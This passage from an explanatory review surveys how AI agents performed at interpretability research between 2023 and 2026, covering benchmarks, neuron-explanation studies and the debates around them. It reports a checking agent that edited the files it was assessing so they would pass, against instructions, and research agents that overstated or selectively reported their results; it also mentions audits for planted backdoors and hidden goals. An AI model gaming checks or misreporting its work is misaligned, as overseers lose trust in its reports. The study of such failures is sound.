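On average, the agent's groups were better than random ones and worse than the published ones. Its best run beat the published groups on three circuits, partly because the agent had many attempts. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published analysis, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

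The score could help a researcher choose among several runs, but it measures only the grouping. An agent could group all the name movers together, wrongly describe them as punctuation detectors, and still get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

### Circuits with built-in answers

Another way to avoid doubtful and memorised answers is to build models whose circuits are known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers from an existing collection. The collection's makers had written short programs, compiled each one into a transformer, and retrained it so that its weights looked more natural while its circuit stayed the same. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the lines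 of code they implement. They left out the gift circuit because language models might have memorised it.

One of these programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. In its circuit, an MLP in the first layer marks whether each token is "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages those marks. An agent received five inputs with their outputs and the names of the two components. It had to describe each component, assign it one of five roles and say what the whole circuit computes.

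Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, short for "hypothesize, validate, explain". For each component, HyVE writes code to observe its activity, proposes a hypothesis, and then plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. It receives the list of roles only at the end, so the list can't influence its hypotheses.

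On the "x" program, HyVE running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE guessed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and the model's answer changed almost exactly as if the token had been a "c". The reverse swap had the corresponding effect.

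Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten circuits.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the component's description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
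| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The 79 per cent for roles is less impressive than it looks, because the five roles are unevenly distributed and each applies either to attention heads or to MLPs. A rule that called every attention head an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent, without examining any activations. The written descriptions are a better test, and the best score on them was 0.59.

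The 83 per cent score for tasks has a different weakness, because an agent can often infer the task from the five examples. HyVE's instructions even told it to trust the examples if they conflicted with its findings about the components. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77 per cent of the time, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four.

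Most of the failures came after HyVE had formed a hypothesis. Human raters checked a sample of 17 components to see whether each hypothesis followed from what HyVE had observed. For the three proprietary models, it nearly always did, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. The plans for testing the hypotheses were rated lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. One hypothesis was that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens to detect spam, but the proposed test did not check whether the MLP combined information.

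GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often tested only part of the hypothesis. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or misused library functions, which should become rarer as models get better at coding. An incomplete test is harder to notice because the code still runs and produces a number.

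Khan and colleagues also removed the validation stage altogether. Gemini's task score fell from 83 to 69 per cent and Claude's from 75 to 65, while GPT-5.4 lost three points and Qwen one. Validation therefore helped, but the agents got most of their score from the first guess. Someone relying on the explanation would still want it tested, since a wrong guess can look as plausible as a correct one.

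The final experiment used ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had given the best account of the tasks in the small models, got seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's output pointed towards the answer, even when interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are thin evidence about Gemini, but the result shows that a ranking on small artificial circuits can carry over poorly to an ordinary model.

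### Finding one feature among 131,072

In all of these tests, people chose the components to explain. In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando described a system that also looks for features. One agent compares how features respond to different sets of prompts, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages, and selects the features that best distinguish the sets. Another agent then proposes a description, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, and revises the description based on the results.

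For one feature, the original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised descriptions added that the text was informal French. Overall, a revised description ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

These percentages are hard to interpret because up to four revisions competed against one original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same measures that guided the revisions. The French example is better evidence that revision can help, though it covers only one feature.

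*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten agents on searching for features in sparse autoencoders. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text or job adverts, and one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent must find the feature that best represents the concept among the 131,072 in that layer's sparse autoencoder. It can test up to 64 texts at a time, either to see which features they activate or to measure particular features on them. It then submits one feature as its answer.

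Tan and colleagues compared that feature with a reference feature that people had selected, using 20 texts the agents did not see. Eight of the texts express the concept and 12 don't, including difficult cases such as English sentences about Portuguese.

The *rank score* measures how prominent the feature is. For each text that expresses the concept, a program ranks all 131,072 features from most to least active. If r is the average rank of the agent's feature and r* that of the reference feature, then

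rank score = 100 × 2r* / (r + r*).

Matching the reference gives 100, and a feature with twice its average rank gets 67. A more prominent feature can score above 100.

The *activation score* measures selectivity. The eight texts with the concept and the 12 without it make 96 pairs. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the text with the concept activates the feature more, with ties counting as half. The score is

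activation score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and therefore a score near 0.

The *steering score* measures the feature's effect on what Gemma writes. Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions normally, with the feature's direction added to its activations, and with a random direction of the same length added. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. If T is the average rating for each condition, then

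steering score = 100 × max(0, [T(feature) − max(T(normal), T(random))] / 4).

The overall score is the average of these three. The Portuguese task shows how they can diverge.

| Portuguese, layer 9 | Feature chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol | Reference feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 642.6 | 13.0 |
| Rank score | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Activation score | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Steering score | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| Overall | 64.2 | 95.0 |

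Sol's feature perfectly separated Portuguese from everything else and steered Gemma slightly better than the reference feature did. It lost 31 points overall only because many other features were more active on the same texts. Either feature would work for detecting or producing Portuguese.

These are the average scores over all 20 tasks and three runs.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
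|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
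| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents came close to the reference on selectivity, but the highest steering score, from Grok 4.6, was little more than half the reference score. Tan and colleagues describe this as a weakness in causal validation. However, the agents could only measure activations and had no tool for testing steering. The result shows that features chosen this way often steer badly, but it doesn't show how well agents would do with a steering tool.

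The comparison with the reference features is uneven in other ways. Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to select those features, which gave the reference an advantage on the activation score. They also kept a preset steering strength for each reference feature but tuned the strength for any other feature, rejecting strengths that made Gemma incoherent on a few practice prompts. The reference is also not always the best feature available. For property listings, it raised the concept rating by 39 per cent of the maximum, while two features that agents had chosen raised it by 90 and 94 per cent, though both also made many of Gemma's answers repetitive or incoherent.

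The agents' notes and experiments show where their reasoning went wrong. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 translated a passage into three languages, then chose a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). It had designed a suitable test but ignored the result. The same model did much better in the search for a cat feature. It found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and saw an even stronger response. It concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

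GLM-5.2 made a mistake similar to Opus 5's when it looked for a feature for patients' symptoms. As a control, it wrote a medical history with no symptoms, and its candidate feature activated strongly on it. GLM-5.2 dismissed this result and submitted the feature. When Tan and colleagues steered Gemma with that feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma answered as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

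More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 came first after writing an average of 39 different texts per task, while Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. The agents were also inconsistent. Kimi chose the same feature in all three runs on only half of the tasks. Taking the best of Grok's three runs on every task would have raised its steering score from 31.5 to 46.0, but an agent without a steering test can't directly tell which run is best.

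Tan and colleagues also compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from general capability tests. They found a rank correlation of 0.80 with the overall score, but with only four models.

| Model | General index | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

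The two rankings differ only in the order of Sol and Gemini. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.80.

Four models can finish in 24 orders, and four of those would give a correlation of at least 0.80, so a result this high would occur by chance one time in six. The correlation was 1.00 for the activation score but only 0.40 for both rank and steering. The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3, the overall leader. It is weak support for a forecast that general progress will carry over to interpretability research.

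### The agents' share of the research

The 2023 labelling procedure left most of the six research steps to people and ordinary code. In the 2026 evaluations, agents took part in nearly all of the steps but showed the following weaknesses.

| Step | Who carried it out in 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Researchers, who set every circuit and concept | Not tested |
| Forming a hypothesis | Agents | On famous circuits, the hypothesis may come from memory |
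| Designing a test | Agents, within the tools they had | Some tests covered only part of the hypothesis |
| Running the test | Agents' own code or supplied tools | Frequent coding errors in some models |
| Reading the result | Agents | They sometimes dismissed a result that contradicted their choice |
| Judging what it establishes | Agents decided when to stop, and researchers scored the answer | Agents accepted explanations that they had not tested causally |

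This corresponds to level 3 on King's scale of scientific autonomy. Progress since 2023 is clearest in the design of tests. GPT-4 labeled GPT-2 neurons using excerpts that someone else had selected, whereas Opus 5 came up with the "Copycat killer" test itself.

By December 2026, newer models had superseded many of those tested. Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4.1, 4.8 and 5 to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 to GPT-6.2, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4. K3.1 Pro had succeeded Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 had succeeded GLM-5.2. The scores therefore likely understate what agents could do by the end of the year, especially where bad code lowered them. Better models would not fix the problems with the benchmarks, though, and may even have memorized more of the published circuits.

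### Using agents to check the research

Agents can also judge existing research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they hold on new data or models. They used it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20, of which ten replicated published work and ten answered open questions. People had written the other ten.

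Three of the study's authors divided the same projects among themselves and assessed them with the same checklist. They found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and reported another 51 that the human assessors had not marked. The agent and the humans agreed on more than 80 per cent of the checklist items, but agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when the agent could not run the code. The human assessors took 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took under 30 minutes for projects by other agents and about an hour for projects by people.

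The 51 extra failures are not all oversights by the human assessors. The agent assessed each project three times, and an item was marked as failed if it failed in any run, which raises the number of failures. Some disagreements were about minor matters, such as whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant.

Other problems were serious. In a replication of the gift circuit, the research agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's original performance. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without saying so.

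The 20 failures that only people found often took more context to detect. In one project, a research agent reported that a neuron had a support value of +0.13 for a whole set of multilingual tasks. A human assessor noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents should check whether code runs and results replicate, while people judge novelty, importance and scope.

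The checking agent also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was assessing so that they would pass, despite an instruction not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to catch any further changes.

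## Late 2026: research agents return to explaining neurons

Most of the agents tested in 2026 worked on attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features, because much of the field had given up on single neurons. Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron project and now worked at Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up for bad reasons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, even by its most generous measure, his OpenAI project had counted only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable.

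### Why Cammarata changed his mind

The case against neurons began with image models. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

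Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

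InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless to interpret because almost none of its neurons were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with other researchers' architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, and by his judgement 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the neurons hard to interpret, the smallest models should have been the hardest to interpret, since they have the fewest neurons to represent concepts. He found instead that their neurons covered broader concepts. A small model might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for different kinds of car.

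He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect a wider range of things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. This matters for automation because, if the things a neuron detects grew out of one another, an agent that finds one can look for the others among related concepts. Superposition pairs concepts more or less arbitrarily, so finding one would give the agent no hint about the rest.

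Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. She expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is much greater there. She argues that also having it in the neurons would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

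### What counts as one job

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero, so the distinction made little difference in 2023. Many newer models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(v) = v / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).

The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is −6, SiLU gives about −0.01, and the activation stays near zero for typical values of the second factor. If g · x is 4, SiLU gives about 3.93, and the sign of the activation depends on u · x. The activation is about 7.9 when u · x is 2 and about −7.9 when it is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so its positive and negative poles move the residual stream in opposite directions. The two poles can also respond to quite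 different text.

Counting poles is reasonable, and Choi and colleagues had also described the two signs separately in 2024, but it is more lenient than the 2023 count. A neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of neurons have one main job on each side, and many of those would have two jobs in all.

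Cammarata warns against relying on the number. The share depends on the layer, on what counts as "one thing" (the same idiom in two languages, for instance), and above all on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. Lowering that threshold, he writes, tends to add related things more than it makes a legible neuron illegible. For example, Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that weakly activates on other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that weakly activates on MAGA hats and people connected with him. In the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He had tried leaving the overall score out of the essay, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

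### What Goodfire's agents found

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published relevant data from a study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a rise of 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This result supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, since removing the weak ones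 raised the loss only slightly.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check of the result, points out that Goodfire left untouched the shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert counted, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons. The paper also measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them.

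| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a full account of one prediction by the largest model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. An account of one behaviour may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders.

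Tigges and colleagues next studied what each neuron is for by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than judging whether the texts that activate it look alike. They grouped these small circuits into *modes*, each a distinct role for the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remained polysemantic even by this standard.

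Research agents produced the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron and then writing in plain language what it does. Goodfire tested the descriptions in four ways.

*Detection.* A judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. Using random text makes the test easier, a weakness it shares with Paulo and colleagues' detection scores. A judge looking for Colorado can reject nearly all random passages on topic alone, whereas passages about Utah would be harder to reject. Missing a rare mode would also barely lower the score. If tornadoes accounted for 1 per cent of the Colorado neuron's activations, a description that omitted them would lose half a percentage point on a test with equal numbers of active and random passages.

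Even with 95 per cent accuracy, the descriptions could make unreliable alarms. Suppose a neuron activates on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The alarms would be much more reliable if most of the judge's errors were misses, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

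*Simulation.* The judge also predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Goodfire then measured how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these predictions could repair:

recovery = damage repaired by the simulated activations / most damage that could be repaired.

In the high-activation range, the simulations recovered 73 per cent of the repairable loss. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be repaired, a 73 per cent recovery repairs about 0.0058. This is a better measure than the correlation that OpenAI mostly used in 2023, because it gives more weight to activations that the model depends on. However, it leaves out weak activations and the loss that cannot be repaired, and it tests only one neuron at a time. If someone replaced thousands of neurons with simulations, the errors could add up, and the overall recovery might be lower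 than 73 per cent.

*Input synthesis.* A model given only the descriptions of neurons wrote text that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, compared with about 4 million tokens in OpenAI's 2023 search. This is the most impressive of the results, because a vague label like "related to food" would hardly be enough to beat the best of 10 billion tokens. But it tests only whether the description contains something that strongly activates the neuron. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, a description that mentioned only cats could still produce a record activation.

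The mode classification test concerns which of a neuron's modes is active, so it applies to the neurons for which a single label would be most misleading. It is the only one of the four tests for which the study's abstract gives no headline figure.

High scores on such tests need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical error, found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Goodfire compared neurons with random directions in its analysis of circuits, which can show whether neurons are better units than arbitrary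 ones in the same trained model. Running the agents on an untrained network would instead show how convincing a description they can write when there is nothing to find.

Goodfire sells interpretability products and services, so it gains if customers believe neural networks are easy to read. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest in the results makes replication by people outside the company more valuable, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The 90 per cent claim is the one inneratom-ai has said it will test next.

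### Judging neurons by what they add

Some support came two weeks later from another company, Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so they could use a tool called the J-lens to see which concepts that vector promotes.

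One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct illustrates the difference. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it has to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the output "John", although judged by its inputs alone it is a clear case of polysemanticity. The automated description that Choi and colleagues published for this neuron in 2024 does not mention John.

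In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which is evidence against the concern that each layer represents concepts in its own way. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, as earlier researchers had found, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

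The 1 per cent figure depends on the J-lens reading the vectors correctly. It also covers only what neurons output, while many users of a label would need to know what makes the neuron fire. Someone who used the "John" neuron to watch for password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study, even if the neuron's output is clean.

Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), therefore tested neurons in practical use. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. This is a large change from 2023, when Huang and colleagues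 found that neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels mostly had no more effect than random ones. However, the new selection could also draw on the neurons' outputs.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted, such as backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. The 2025 auditing results had depended on what the sparse autoencoder was trained on. Neurons avoid this problem because they are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained separately.

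### The dispute

Several researchers thought the October essay claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) summarised his complaint as being that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

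Cammarata replied that some people had indeed taken his claims too far. He said that his news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. All these comments came before the November study, which partly answers the "hunch" objection with measurements.

It does less to answer Hilton. His 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher could identify the main function of 90 per cent of neurons and still be unable to say what determines whether the model deceives a user, because that depends on how the neurons work together.

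The connections between neurons may be hard to interpret even if the neurons are not. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that components communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are components, so some pairs will appear to have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful to the model. An agent that read the weights directly could therefore report a link between two neurons that are never active together. The paper, written by Anthropic researchers, also starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic, which Shone and Dunlap disputed on another Anthropic blog three months later.

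*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, raises a separate objection about the choice of text. It argues that interpretability is supposed to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so good explanations on ordinary text are not enough. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The argument seems right for safety work, because a neuron could have one main function on web text and a different one on the rare inputs that an auditor cares about most.

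### How much better explainers contributed

Research agents have replaced the single GPT-4 prompt used in 2023, but the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent also differ in the subject model, the tools and the criterion. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much of the change is due to better AI. To find out, someone would have to run the 2026 agents on GPT-2 XL, run the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B, and score all the results in the same way.

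Two results are direct evidence that the subject model matters. Cammarata's InceptionV1 became legible when retrained at the same size and on the same data, and OpenAI had found in 2023 that changing the activation function made a language model's neurons easier to explain. The first result comes from an image model and relies on Cammarata's own judgement, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3 has the same cause. The effect of model size is even less certain. OpenAI's scores fell as its subject models grew, but Cammarata reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

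Individual cases show most clearly how better tools help. The description of the "John" neuron came from an explainer that was given only the text around the neuron's activations. A more capable explainer might have guessed the answer, but the J-lens shows it directly. Cammarata gives a similar example, in which a tool that used only the preceding text reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

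The criterion has also changed in a way that raises the score. Huang and colleagues counted it as an error when a neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" after the word "on". An auditor asking how many jobs the neuron has might decide that it has only one, related to what follows "on". The newer standard may well be better, since it concerns what the neuron does in the model. But a neuron from 2023 could pass it without a better description.

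The agents' clearest achievement is producing text that beat a 10-billion-token corpus, a result that is hard to attribute to a lenient criterion. They also made it practical to run experiments on many neurons, whereas the 2023 procedure only read excerpts. The agents account for some of the improvement, but how much can't be calculated from the published figures.

People made the decision to return to neurons. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons and circuits before he concluded that he had misread his own 2019 evidence. In terms of the six research steps, he chose the question and judged what an old result established, while the agents formed and tested hypotheses about the neurons.

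## Whether the results form one series that can be extrapolated

Between May 2023 and November 2026, researchers published many figures on how well AI explains neural networks, and the later ones are mostly higher. Extending a trend line through them makes sense only if they repeatedly measure the same thing. The table lists thirteen of the main results and what each measured. A dash means that no human score accompanies the headline figure.

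| Study | Explainer or agent, with its release date | Subject model | What it explained | Metric | Result | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, May 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Simulation | 0.15 | Contractors scored higher, but also low |
| Schwettmann and colleagues, September 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Artificial functions | Functions | Share adequately described | 52% | Known answers |
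| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Claude 2 (July 2023) | One-layer model | Features | Guessing the effect on the next token | 74% | – |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4V (September 2023) | Three image models | Neurons | Activation on predicted images | Often close to experts | Experts, on a quarter of the neurons |
| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | Gemma 2 9B | Features | Detection | 0.74 | 0.74 |
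| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-4o-mini with extra training (July 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | Simulation | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | An earlier Claude model | Claude Haiku 3.5, altered | Whole model | Hidden goal found | 13% | Three of four teams |
| Haklay and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | Silhouette score | 0.03 | 0.21 |
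| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Haiku 3.5, altered | Whole model | Hidden goal found | 12–15% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 84 small transformers | Circuit components | Quality of description | 0.59 | Known answers |
| Tan and colleagues, September 2026 | Kimi K3 (2026) | Gemma 2 9B | Features, found by search | Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
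| Cammarata, October 2026 | Preliminary audits | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Share with one main job | About 90% | – |
| Tigges and colleagues, November 2026 | Research agents | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons | Detection | 95% | – |

Of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen results, only three share a metric even in name. The two simulation scores come from different subject models, simulators and mixtures of text. One detection score is for features of Gemma and the other for neurons of Qwen. The two searches for a hidden goal are the closest to a repeated test, but their conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

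Results from the same month can also differ widely. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues reported an average simulation score of 0.61, while Paulo and colleagues got about 0.30 from both models they tested. A forecaster would have concluded that the 2023 average of 0.15 had doubled or quadrupled in 17 months, depending on which result they picked. Choi and colleagues' figure fell to 0.38 when they changed the simulator.

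Publication dates can also distort the trend, because papers often test models that are several months old. GPT-4 had been out for two months when OpenAI published its neuron descriptions. Claude Opus 4.1 had been out for seven months when Haklay and colleagues published, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The two papers are 34 months apart but the two models are only 29 months apart, so a plot by publication date would make progress between them look about 15 per cent slower than it was. This happens only when the delay varies, since a constant delay would shift the line without changing its slope.

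### How much the scores move without any progress

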